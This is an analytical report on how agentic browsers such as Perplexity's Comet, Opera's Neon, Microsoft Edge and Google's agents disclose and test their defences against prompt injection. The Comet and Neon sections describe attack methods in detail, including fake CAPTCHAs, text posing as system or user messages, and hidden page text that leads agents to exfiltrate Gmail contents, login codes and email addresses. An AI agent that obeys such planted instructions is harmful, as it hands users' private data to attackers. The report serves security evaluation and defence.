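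Auto browse brought the agent back to the user's own Chrome, but without Mariner's original restriction to the active tab. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, it works across the user's open tabs and can access every site where the user is signed in. Google restricts it to websites and actions relevant to the task. This rule suits tasks that involve several sites, but users cannot easily verify the software's judgement of relevance, whereas they could check the active-tab limit at a glance.

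Google openly lists mistakes that auto browse might make, including buying something without the user's permission. It also tells users that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases. Users are therefore responsible for failures without knowing how common they are. In October 2026 Google extended the feature to paying subscribers in India, on computers and Android phones (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*).

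A newer agent, Gemini Spark, can use either kind of browser. At the end of July 2026, it gained access to signed-in accounts and saved credentials in Chrome, with the user's permission (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing there, but Spark may continue the task in a remote browser or with another tool, so the user has to cancel it separately.

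The help pages for Gemini Agent, auto browse and Spark lack test results, as Mariner's did. Engadget's *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* complained that Google had given no concrete details of its safety tools beyond a general statement about layered defences. That is a little unfair, because the statement comes from Parker's post, which describes the layers at length.

Developers who build agents with Google's models are in a similar position. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, wrote that Google had trained the model against prompt injection attacks, but gave no figures. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had published no research or red-team results to support this. Chrome's agent checks every page it sees for injected instructions, but the equivalent scan of screenshots for developers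 is optional and off by default, according to Google's developer guide, *Computer use*.

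## Tests done but not published: Perplexity's Comet

Google mentioned safety evaluations when it announced Mariner but never published results for the product. Perplexity had results from an outside test of Comet before it launched the browser, but the test became public only seven months after the launch. Trail of Bits, the security company that ran the test, described it in a post on 20 February 2026, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. In April 2025, Trail of Bits engineers had built web pages that took a user's emails from Gmail when the user asked Comet to summarize the page.

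### What readers could learn at launch

Coverage of Comet's launch on 9 July 2025 described how much its assistant could access. The assistant gained access to the user's open tabs as soon as it started, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025). PPC Land's *Perplexity launches Comet AI browser for $200 Max subscribers* cited TechCrunch's finding that users had to let Perplexity view their screen, send emails, access their contacts and change their calendar to use the advanced features. In TechCrunch's tests the assistant summarised pages well but struggled to enter dates correctly when booking airport parking.

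Neither report mentions a security test, by Perplexity or anyone else. SiliconANGLE could not establish which AI models ran Comet, so readers did not know which model card to look for. Johnivan (2025), in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*, described Comet as built on a foundation of privacy. A privacy promise mainly concerns what a company does with its users' data, so users could not learn from it whether a stranger's web page could make the assistant hand that data over.

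Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October 2025. Its announcement called Comet "the most sought-after AI product of the year" and said that millions of people had joined the waitlist, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*. Abdullahi (2025), in *Perplexity Throws Open the Doors to Its Comet AI Browser*, reported that the company presented the free release as part of a mission to build "a better internet". An Android version followed on 20 November (Bloomberg Government, *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry*, 2025). By then, the flaw that Brave's researchers published in August was public, but the audit was not.

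| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trail of Bits takes Gmail contents through Comet's assistant | Perplexity and Trail of Bits |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet launches for subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on the waitlist | Everyone |
| 25 July 2025 | Brave reports a flaw of the same class | Perplexity and Brave |
| 28 July 2025 | Brave finds Perplexity's first fix incomplete | Perplexity and Brave |
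| 20 August 2025 | Brave publishes the flaw | Everyone |
| 2 October 2025 | Comet becomes free | Everyone |
| 20 February 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its account of the audit | Everyone |

### The April audit

Trail of Bits started with a threat model, which describes what an attacker could reach and how. The engineers divided Comet into two zones. The user's computer held the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and the agent's sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the user's history carried data between the two. An instruction planted in a page could therefore reach the servers with the rest of the page and come back as a command to a browser logged in to the user's accounts.

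The engineers found four ways to make the assistant obey a page:

- They presented the instructions as guidance on how to summarise the page.
- They invented a security check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test that is supposed to tell people from software), and asked the agent to complete it.
- They formatted text to look like instructions from the system itself.
- They formatted text to look like a message from the user.

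They combined these techniques into five working attacks. In each one, the user asked only for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the contents of the user's Gmail ended up on the attacker's server. Most used a link that appeared to lead to another page on the attacker's site but redirected the agent to Gmail. In one, the agent then put the email text into a web address and opened that address, sending the text to the attacker. Chrome's later block on addresses written by the model is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

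The engineers' first draft of an attack contained accidental spelling mistakes, and it worked. To their surprise, when they corrected the spelling, the agent classified the text as fraudulent and did not act on it. Such a small change reversed the outcome, so a fix that stops one version of an attack may not stop a slightly different one.

Trail of Bits clearly explains who tested Comet, how they did it and what they found, which answers much of the third and fifth of the six questions. Its engineers write that the agent "often" followed certain kinds of instruction, but they do not give the number of attempts or an attack success rate. They also do not identify the version they tested, explain how Perplexity fixed each attack, or mention a retest.

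### Did Perplexity close the gaps before launch?

In the post, Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". Sixteen days after the launch, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave told Perplexity about a very similar attack.

In the demonstration, a user clicked a button to summarise a Reddit discussion and did nothing more. A hidden passage in one comment caused the assistant to get an email address from the user's Perplexity account page and then a one-time login code from Gmail. The assistant posted both in a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them and take over the account.

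Like the April attacks, this one started with a request for a summary and reached the user's Gmail. Trail of Bits had tested pages that an attacker controlled. Brave's attack was worse in that it worked from a comment on a legitimate site, so avoiding suspicious sites would not have protected the user.

Brave's finding counts heavily against what Polley said if by "these gaps" he meant the underlying weakness. If he meant only the five specific attacks, Perplexity could have stopped all of them and still have been vulnerable to Brave's. Chaikin and Sahib attributed the flaw to Comet passing page content to its model without separating it from the user's request. One of Trail of Bits' five recommendations was to establish that separation.

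Even the broader reading is still possible, because Brave's researchers worked from outside and could not inspect Perplexity's servers. Perplexity may have separated the two kinds of text in a way that the model did not always follow. An update between 9 and 25 July could also have reopened a gap that was closed at launch. But Perplexity has not supplied the evidence that either explanation needs. The narrow reading needs much less evidence, so Perplexity most likely fixed the attacks it had seen and left the general weakness in place.

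Perplexity's response to Brave fits this pattern. According to Chaikin and Sahib's published timeline, the company acknowledged the report within two days and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete a day later. The second fix was also incomplete, and Brave reported the problem again. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* reports a more general statement, in which the company acknowledged some vulnerabilities and said it had deployed fixes.

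ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), published four days after Comet became free, showed that hidden text could still inject instructions and make the browser display phishing links. Perplexity later reclassified the report as more serious.

A few facts would settle what Perplexity had closed by 9 July:

- whether the five April attacks still worked on the version that Perplexity released
- what Perplexity changed in response to each attack, and when
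- whether Brave's attack also worked on the April version and the launch version
- whether any update between 9 and 25 July altered how Comet handled page content

An outsider cannot recover these facts by installing an old copy of Comet, because part of the assistant ran on Perplexity's servers and the company could change it at any time. Only Perplexity, or Trail of Bits if it kept records of a retest, could provide them.

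Perplexity could have named the auditor, the scope and the number of flaws fixed without describing the attacks. Eight days after Comet's launch, OpenAI published a similar count for biological misuse of ChatGPT agent and left out the attack details. There are good reasons to keep such details private for a while. A company needs time to repair flaws before attackers learn about them, and Trail of Bits notes that other AI agents face similar attacks, so the details could have put users of other products at risk. But if Perplexity really had closed the gaps by 9 July, it could have published a short summary that day at little risk to Comet's users.

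### The Index entry for Comet

The AI Agent Index entry for Comet lists "None found" under third-party testing. That was accurate at the end of 2025 because the audit, by then eight months old, was still private. By coincidence, Trail of Bits published its account of the audit on the same day the University of Cambridge announced the Index's findings.

The correction round could not easily have solved the problem, because the Index used only public material. Perplexity could have told the researchers about the audit, but they would have had no published document to cite.

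The Index lists 23 agents without information on third-party testing, but at least one of them, Comet, had undergone a serious outside test. The total is therefore an upper limit on the number with no outside testing, and the true number could be a good deal lower. Still, someone choosing a browser in the autumn of 2025 could not take Comet's audit into account, either as a sign that Perplexity took security seriously or as a warning about Gmail.

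A filled field, by contrast, could lead readers to overestimate how much outside testing was done. The annotators recorded that Comet complied with SOC 2, a standard under which auditors examine how a company protects its customers' data. An auditor can approve a company's data handling without checking whether a web page can hijack its browser's agent, so compliance doesn't show that outsiders tested the browser.

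The entry's autonomy rating has a different weakness. The annotators had to infer it from using the product. They placed Comet between levels 4 and 5 on the Index's five-level scale. At level 5, the user can only watch. They could not choose between the two levels because they never saw Comet ask for approval. Comet may never ask, or the annotators may not have tried a task that would have made it ask. Under approval requirements they wrote "Not applicable", but "None found" would have been safer because "Not applicable" sounds like a confirmed absence.

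The annotators also noted that outsiders had scrutinized a hidden interface in Comet that could run commands on the user's operating system. This goes well beyond clicking and typing in a browser, and neither of the detailed launch reports mentions it. Even the first of the six questions, on what the agent can see and do, therefore had an incomplete answer at launch.

### New controls in November 2025

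Trail of Bits refers readers to a research paper and a Perplexity blog post on mitigating prompt injection for an account of how the company dealt with the audit's findings. The paper dates from November 2025, too late to document the state of Comet at launch. Perplexity also gave users several new controls that month.

Holguin (2025) reported in *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* that Privacy Snapshot, a panel on Comet's start page, let users change permissions for their browsing history, open tabs and site access. Users could also block the assistant from acting on particular websites or turn it off, according to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*.

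Blocking the assistant on chosen sites may be the strongest of these controls. If it works as described, a user who blocks Gmail should be safe from the attacks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, even if the assistant follows a hostile page's instructions. But the assistant can then no longer help with email, and Perplexity had advertised Comet for "wrangling inboxes". Users also have to know about the risk to choose the right sites to block.

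ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that Comet began to show a step-by-step record of what the agent clicked and read. Comet also began asking users how they wanted to proceed with a task, with options that included browsing by hand and letting Comet browse once. This seems inconsistent with the "Not applicable" in the Index, although permission at the start of a task differs from confirmation before a particular action. In Brave's demonstration, a user who had agreed to a summary would have had no further chance to object.

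Perplexity also emphasised that Comet kept passwords on the user's device and, as Holguin put it, sent only minimal context to the company's servers. This helps protect users against a breach at Perplexity, but it does much less against prompt injection, because in the April attacks the user was already logged in. "Minimal context" can also include a lot of information. In a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), judges described how Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser, which would include any messages visible in an open inbox, and sends them to Perplexity's servers for instructions.

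### BrowseSafe, a detector for planted instructions

The research paper *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which Polley co-wrote, presents a detector model that scans pages for planted instructions. It also presents a benchmark for testing such detectors. Perplexity released both, and the AI Agent Index lists BrowseSafe among Comet's safeguards.

In the design that Zhang and colleagues describe, developers mark every tool that can return outside content, such as web pages, emails or calendar entries. When the agent uses one of these tools, the detector scans the raw content while the main model plans its next step. The system divides long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if the detector flags any piece. The agent receives a notice instead of the page, so it can change course and inform the user. The notice leaves out the details of the attack because they could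 still mislead the agent.

The benchmark has 14,719 sample pages, some of which contain planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues modelled them on real pages from a browser agent with millions of users. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and invisible text for screen readers, because detectors can otherwise score well by flagging anything hidden. Average accuracy across more than 20 detectors fell from 90.2% on pages without such features to 81.2% on pages with three of them.

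The researchers reserved 3,680 pages for testing. BrowseSafe's results on them were:

| Measure | What it means | BrowseSafe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacked pages that the detector flags | 0.841 |
| Precision | Share of flagged pages that really contain an attack | 0.978 |
| F1 | A combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.904 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of attacked pages flagged and the share of clean pages passed | 0.912 |

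BrowseSafe had the highest F1 score of the models in the study and took less than a second per page, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took more than 20. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, caught more attacks, flagging up to 87% of attacked pages against BrowseSafe's 84%, but also raised many more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues set BrowseSafe's threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 1% and note that a rate of 5% or 10% would catch considerably more attacks. If one page in a thousand on the open web contained an attack, a 1% rate would still produce about ten false alarms for every page that contained an attack.

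The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported, citing the company, that BrowseSafe detected 91% of attacks. The paper does not support that figure. BrowseSafe detected 84% of attacks, so it missed about 16 in every 100 rather than nine. The 91% figure matches its balanced accuracy, which also takes into account how often it correctly leaves clean pages alone.

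The score also depends on how closely an attack resembles the training examples. F1 dropped to 0.863 when the researchers left whole types of attack out of training, and to 0.788 when they left out examples with instructions hidden in particular places on a page. BrowseSafe read only text, so it offered no protection against instructions in images, an attack that Brave had demonstrated against Comet in October 2025.

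Zhang and colleagues criticise the large AI developers for keeping the benchmarks behind their system cards private, so others can't repeat the tests. The criticism is fair, and they released their own benchmark, BrowseSafe. But Perplexity's audit was still private when they wrote, and this may have done some harm. Fake security checks, one of the audit's four techniques, had no category of their own in BrowseSafe, although its social engineering category comes close. A follow-up study added fake verification requests a year later because they appeared so often on real websites.

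### Why a detector's score is not Comet's attack success rate

An attack on an agentic browser has to get through several stages. It must pass the detector, the main model must follow it, and no later safeguard may stop the resulting action. For a single attempt, the attack success rate is roughly the product of three shares:

success rate = share that passes the detector × share of those that the model follows × share of those that no later safeguard stops

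BrowseSafe's recall gives only the share of attacks that get past the detector, which was about 16% on the benchmark. With the same recall, about 4% of all attacks would succeed if the model followed half of those that got through and a confirmation step stopped half of the ones it followed, but about 16% would succeed if the model followed them all and nothing else intervened.

The formula also assumes that an attacker tries only once. The follow-up study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when attackers can revise a failed attack. The researchers, from Perplexity and two American universities, collected 32,187 attacks from real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and kept 6,488 from the earlier benchmark. They paired each attacked page with a clean counterpart and trained new detectors on the pairs, including one that reads screenshots.

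They then placed seven AI models in a sandbox, a closed test environment with made-up files and messages, and gave each model 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task and rewrote the planted instructions after every failure. Unrevised attacks succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. With revision, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% for Kimi K2, the least resistant.

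For one model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with their new text detector in front of it.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of unrevised attacks | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

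The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with unrevised attacks but reduced the success of those attacks by only about two thirds, and it barely stopped a patient attacker. This is partly because some attackers only want to disrupt the user's task, and a blocked page can do that. The detector did force the attacker to make more attempts, and on a real website each attempt might take time or attract attention. But it also made the agent less useful for ordinary work.

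The choice of model made a larger difference than the detector. Claude Sonnet 5 without a detector was much harder to attack than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with one. It was harder still when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, and not just give a false answer; those attacks succeeded 8% of the time. Comet users would therefore benefit from knowing which model it uses, but the Index's annotators were unsure, as SiliconANGLE was at launch.

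A company also cannot assume that a model will resist the attacks it can recognise. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had correctly flagged the page as an attack in the classification test.

None of these figures is an attack success rate for Comet. The researchers tested models in a sandbox, without Comet's site blocking or its choice of browsing modes, and in the 15-model test they told the agents not to pause for confirmation. Comet's real rate could be much lower than 84%, or higher for some kinds of attack. To measure it, testers would have to attack the released browser with its current model and all its safeguards on, and be allowed to retry failed attacks.

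### Comet's identity on other websites and Amazon's lawsuit

Websites also had trouble finding out what Comet was doing. A browser normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short line of text sent with each request. The AI Agent Index found no published string for Comet and cites outside reports that it used the same one as Chrome. Its requests also came from the user's home internet address, so they would have looked to a shop like those of an ordinary customer. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

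Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also alleged that Comet created privacy vulnerabilities, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the assistant carries out a task there. The judges limited their decision to the facts of the case and set no general rule for AI agents, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*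 explained. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the district court, and in the meantime Comet can shop on Amazon for its users.

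## Safeguards described but not measured: Opera and Microsoft Edge

Opera announced Browser Operator, an agent inside its existing browser, on 3 March 2025. In Opera's example, a user asks for ten pairs of white tennis socks from Nike and the agent buys them. Opera (2025) argued that Browser Operator protected privacy better than rival agents because it ran in the user's own browser. It needed no virtual machine or browser in the cloud, did not rely on screenshots, and kept user data "locally on the device". Opera published no test results to support this argument. That October, Opera and Microsoft each described their safeguards in much more detail, but again without test results.

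### What running locally protects

Running the browser on the user's machine reduces some risks. The company doesn't have to store login cookies on its servers, where a breach could expose them, and saved passwords can stay on the device.

However, the AI model may still run elsewhere. Sandi Besen, an AI researcher at IBM, said in TechNewsWorld's *Opera Adds Agentic AI to Its Browser* that "everything is done locally on the device", with nothing sent to a model in the cloud. Opera's press release did not make that claim. Opera's *Neon browser AI*, a Q&A about its later browser, explains that Neon's agent runs locally but gets its plans from cloud models. The content of web pages goes to servers at Opera and OpenAI, which delete it after 30 days. If Browser Operator worked the same way, Besen overestimated its privacy. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*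 (2026) describes the same general problem, that when another company owns the model, personal data the agent reads can end up on that company's servers.

Local operation does not prevent prompt injection, and it can make a successful attack worse. Another of TechNewsWorld's experts praised Browser Operator because users would already be logged in to all their accounts, but a hijacked agent would have access to those accounts too. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft Edge Copilot takeover* (2025), Microsoft's earlier web agent ran in a plain copy of Edge on a cloud machine and had no information about the user. That made it less useful but left little for an attacker to steal.

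Browser Operator read a page's underlying structure instead of taking screenshots, but that structure can contain text that is invisible on the screen. Opera's next agent had a flaw involving such hidden text.

### Neon's safeguards

Opera's security team described Neon's defences in a blog post on 21 October 2025, three weeks after the browser's launch.

**Separate tasks.** A Task in Neon is a group of tabs with a common purpose, such as planning a trip. Opera compared it to a "mini-browser" that has no access to other open Tasks or to information elsewhere in Neon. This boundary does not seem to separate logins. Opera has confirmed to users that the agent works on pages where they are logged in, so a hijacked agent could presumably open the user's email within the same Task. The AI Agent Index entry makes this less clear by comparing the agent's environment to a blank Opera browser. In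 an interview on the company's blog, Opera's head of security, Pawel Kurzelewski, recommended giving agents only the access they strictly need, and only for as long as they need it, which is much narrower than access to every logged-in site outside a block list.

Opera's Neon browser checks prompts for "potentially malicious characteristics". Opera did not specify whether "prompts" means only what the user types or also includes the text of web pages. A check on the user's words alone would miss indirect prompt injection. Evaluating the check also requires knowing what share of attacks it catches and how often it flags harmless text. Perplexity published both figures for its own detector about a month later. Opera admitted that the risk of a successful attack could not fall to zero.

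Opera argued that using several AI models makes attacks harder to repeat reliably, because Neon processes prompts differently depending on the model. This protection depends on how often the model changes for the same kind of request. For research, Neon uses whichever model Opera has found best for browsing, so an attacker who targets research requests may face the same model nearly every time. Using several models can also expose users to a weaker one, and the BrowseSafe++ study found very large differences in how well models resist attack.

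Neon "will generally pause" before actions such as completing a transaction or downloading a file. To judge this safeguard, a reader would need the full list of actions and the share of cases in which Neon pauses. OpenAI published that share for ChatGPT agent. The Index's annotators found that users also approve a plan before the agent starts. This step can catch a misunderstood request but not an attack from a hostile page, which the agent would read only after approval. Opera tells users that they are "solely responsible for all acts or omissions" that occur while they use Neon, which would include actions it takes without asking for confirmation.

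**Blocked banking sites.** Opera keeps the agent away from high-risk pages such as banks. This may be the strongest safeguard of the five, because a block can still work when an attack on the model succeeds. Its value depends on which sites Opera blocks, including whether they extend to small banks, brokers and payment services, and on how quickly Opera adds new ones. Opera published none of these details. It also did not mention blocking email, although someone who can read a user's inbox can often reset the passwords for other accounts.

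Opera was still "exploring" further defences, including better filtering of the model's inputs and outputs, and restricting the agent to a safe subset of the browser's functions. Microsoft announced a restriction of this kind for Edge two days later.

### Hundreds of tests without findings

Opera credited "numerous pen-tests" with making Neon safer. In a penetration test, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a second post two days later, Opera wrote that its security team had performed "hundreds of pen-tests". The number means little without a definition, because a penetration test can be several weeks of work by a team or a single attempt with one hostile page. Opera did not explain what its testers tried, what they found or what they left unfixed.

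The Index therefore lists "None found" in its Neon entry for the kinds of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing and benchmarks. The four safety fields with content cover guardrails, sandboxing, the bug bounty and one known flaw. The sandboxing field partly concerns Neon Make, a separate feature that creates websites and other files on a cloud machine, whereas the browsing agent runs on the user's computer.

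Opera's testers either missed that known flaw or did not fix it before Neon launched. Brave had published a similar attack on Comet about six weeks before the launch. No company has solved prompt injection, so one successful attack after hundreds of tests is not damning. But a short summary of the tests would have shown whether they covered hidden instructions.

### Two accounts of a dismissed report

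*Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that began when a user opened the attacker's page and asked for a summary. Invisible text on the page made the agent go to the user's Opera account page, copy the email address there and send it to the attacker's server. Neon's AI features require an Opera account, so practically every user had such a page.

Brave reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports for companies. The two companies' accounts of the next few days differ mainly in which details they omit.

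| Date in October 2025 | Brave's account | Opera's account (times in UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Brave reports the flaw | The report arrives at 21:50 with a detailed demonstration |
| 17 | Opera closes the report as "Not Applicable" | No entry |
| 20 | Opera says it dismissed the report accidentally and asks Brave to delay publication | Staff find the report at about 11:30, contact Brave at 16:30 and release a fix at 22:17 |
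| 21 | Opera confirms the fix, and Brave's retest suggests that it works | Brave confirms at 03:29 that the attack no longer works |
| 23 | Opera publishes details of the flaw | Opera publishes details of the flaw |

Opera explained that "the system" had rejected the report as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, and that nobody had noticed until a routine check of rejected reports. This is consistent with what Opera told Brave at the time, and an honest mistake seems the most likely explanation. But Opera left out the date of the closure and the label "Not Applicable", which a researcher could easily take as a deliberate decision. Three days is also rather long for an automatic filter to take, though neither company says whether a person was involved.

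Opera wrote that it dealt with the attack "on the same day". That is true counting from when staff found Brave's report, since the fix followed in under 11 hours, but it came six days after Brave submitted the report. The delay could have been more serious, because Opera found the report only a day before Brave planned to publish, on 21 October. Brave had allowed just a week, though, compared with almost four weeks for its first report on Comet. Brave held back its post until 31 October, according to its *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing*.

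The fix may have been narrow. Chaikin and Sahib blamed Neon for failing to treat page content as untrusted when it built prompts for its model. Opera described a "preliminary fix" and wrote that it was still considering better separation between the user's request and the page. *Opera Neon Agent Security Risks*, a review by the security vendor Adversa AI, says the fix made that separation, but Opera did not claim this. Brave's retest is good evidence that the original attack stopped working, but much weaker evidence that variations on it would fail.

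### Was the risk low?

Opera rated the flaw as low-risk because of Neon's existing safeguards, but did not say which ones would have contained it. It also considered the attack complex because the user had to visit a particular page and then "execute the right command". Getting the user to the page is a real obstacle, but the command is not much of one, because in Brave's demonstration it was a request for a summary, one of the most common uses of an AI browser.

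Chaikin and Sahib warned that the same attack could extract credit card details from a user logged in to their bank. They did not mention that Opera had announced a block on banking sites ten days earlier, and reported no attempt to reach a bank. If the block worked and covered the user's bank, the attack would have failed there. Brave's banking example was therefore weaker than its broader warning about work and email accounts, because Opera had not announced a block on either.

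Opera also argued that its team could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time, and concluded that the method "could not pose a consistent threat to large numbers" of Neon users. The 10% figure is the only attack success rate in either post, and Opera did not say how many trials it ran.

### What a 10% success rate means

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

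1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A one-in-ten success rate limits the risk to any single user, but it does little to stop an attacker who doesn't care whose data they get. If 1,000 Neon users opened the attacker's page and asked for a summary, the attacker could expect about 100 email addresses.

The 10% is itself uncertain, and more so when there are fewer trials. One success in ten trials and ten in 100 both give 10%. A 95% exact interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result at least as high as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a result at least as low would be equally rare. The interval is about 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten and about 5% to 18% for ten in 100.

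| True rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Lower end for 1 in 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 5% | Lower end for 10 in 100 | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | Opera's figure | 65% | 99% |
| 18% | Upper end for 10 in 100 | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 45% | Upper end for 1 in 10 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

If Opera's team tried the attack only ten times, its result could mean that the attack rarely works or that it works nearly half the time. Opera could have reported the number of trials in a few words without helping attackers.

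The 65% figure also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, which may not hold. Opera attributed the failures to randomness in the AI model, which would make attempts roughly independent. But if Neon had given one user in ten a vulnerable model and everyone else a resistant one, repeating the attack on someone with the resistant model would have achieved nothing, and the 65% would be too high.

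Attackers who adapt usually raise the success rate. They can reword a failed attack, which gives later attempts a better chance. They can also practise on their own copy of the browser and show victims only the version that worked. In the BrowseSafe++ tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, unrevised attacks succeeded in 4% of tasks. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in about 28% of tasks, but attackers who revised their instructions after each failure succeeded in 79% within eight attempts. With 64 attempts, the expected rate for independent attempts (93%) and the measured rate for revised ones (94%) were almost the same, probably because a few tasks resisted almost every revision. Opera's team tried to reproduce one reported attack and did not mention trying to improve it, so attackers who refine it may exceed the team's 10% success rate.

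Other companies have published attack success rates in documents for ordinary users. On its safety page for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to be effective. As with Opera's figure, Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts beside the figure, and new techniques may succeed more often than known ones. But the rate comes from a range of attacks and describes the current configuration.

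### Microsoft's safeguards for Edge

Microsoft launched an agent called Actions in Edge on 23 October 2025, the day Opera disclosed Neon's flaw, as an experimental preview that users had to switch on. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), published the same day, is much more specific than Opera's posts.

| Safeguard in October 2025 | Opera Neon | Actions in Edge |
|---|---|---|
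| Which sites the agent may use | All except blocked high-risk pages | A curated list, plus sites the user approves |
| Banking sites | Blocked | The agent stops and asks permission |
| Saved passwords | Stay on the device "as much as possible" | The model cannot use them |
| Downloads | The agent "will generally pause" | Disabled |
| Text from web pages | Opera analyses "prompts" for malicious characteristics | Microsoft marks it as untrusted and checks it at several stages |
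| Published test results | One success rate for one attack | None |

The allow list is the most important difference. In Edge's default Balanced Mode, the agent could use only sites on Microsoft's curated list unless the user approved another. In Strict Mode, the user had to approve every site. Neon's agent could therefore have used a dangerous site that nobody had catalogued, while Edge's would have needed the user's approval first.

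An attack like Brave's would have met more obstacles in Edge. The attacker's page would presumably not have been on the list, so Edge would have asked the user first. A user who wanted a summary might well have agreed, and the agent could then also have sent data back to that site. But a second AI model checked whether each site was relevant to the task, and it might have flagged a sudden visit to an account page. An attacker who planted instructions in a comment on a listed site would have avoided the initial prompt. The list's protection therefore depends on how many sites with user comments it included, and Microsoft did not publish the list with the post.

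Microsoft also prevented the agent from opening the browser's settings, launching other programs, choosing files from the user's computer or granting a website access to the camera. These limits are easy to evaluate because they do not depend on a model's judgement, and a user could check several of them in a few minutes.

The checks on page content are harder to evaluate. Microsoft named Azure Prompt Shields, which analyses data for signs of an attack, and labelled two other defences as still in testing. One was spotlighting, which Chrome's agent also uses to counter planted instructions. The other was Task Tracker, which monitors changes in a model's internal activity after it reads outside material to detect whether the model has drifted from the user's request.

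Microsoft promised to report on how effective spotlighting was and on its progress with Task Tracker, but it appears to have published neither report. The spotlighting result would have been particularly useful, given Google DeepMind's earlier finding about adaptive attacks.

In a Transparency Note on its Copilot assistant dated 10 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) described its testing in general terms. Experts attacked both the underlying models and the finished application before release, and people and automated systems scored Copilot's responses for risks such as harmful content and jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the safeguards. Microsoft published no scores. It warned that malicious hidden instructions can deceive agents, but did not mention the Edge agent by name.

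### Edge and Neon since October 2025

Microsoft extended the agent to businesses in November 2025 through a private preview in Edge for Business (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In May 2026 it retired Copilot Mode, the separate setting for AI features in Edge, and built those features into the ordinary browser (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*). The agent is now called Browse with Copilot, and Microsoft is rolling it out to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States.

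Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the agent's help page, lists a third security level that the October post did not mention. At this "Light" level, which Microsoft labels the least secure, the agent can act on most sites without asking. It still cannot use saved passwords, but it can use cookies, so it is logged in wherever the user is. Microsoft advises users to avoid banking, stock trading and credit card details when they start using the agent. On banking and email sites, the agent asks the user to supervise or take over. Opera's block is stricter for banks, if its list is good. Microsoft left the description of the three levels out of what appears to be a later version of the help page, which makes it harder for new users to find the safest one.

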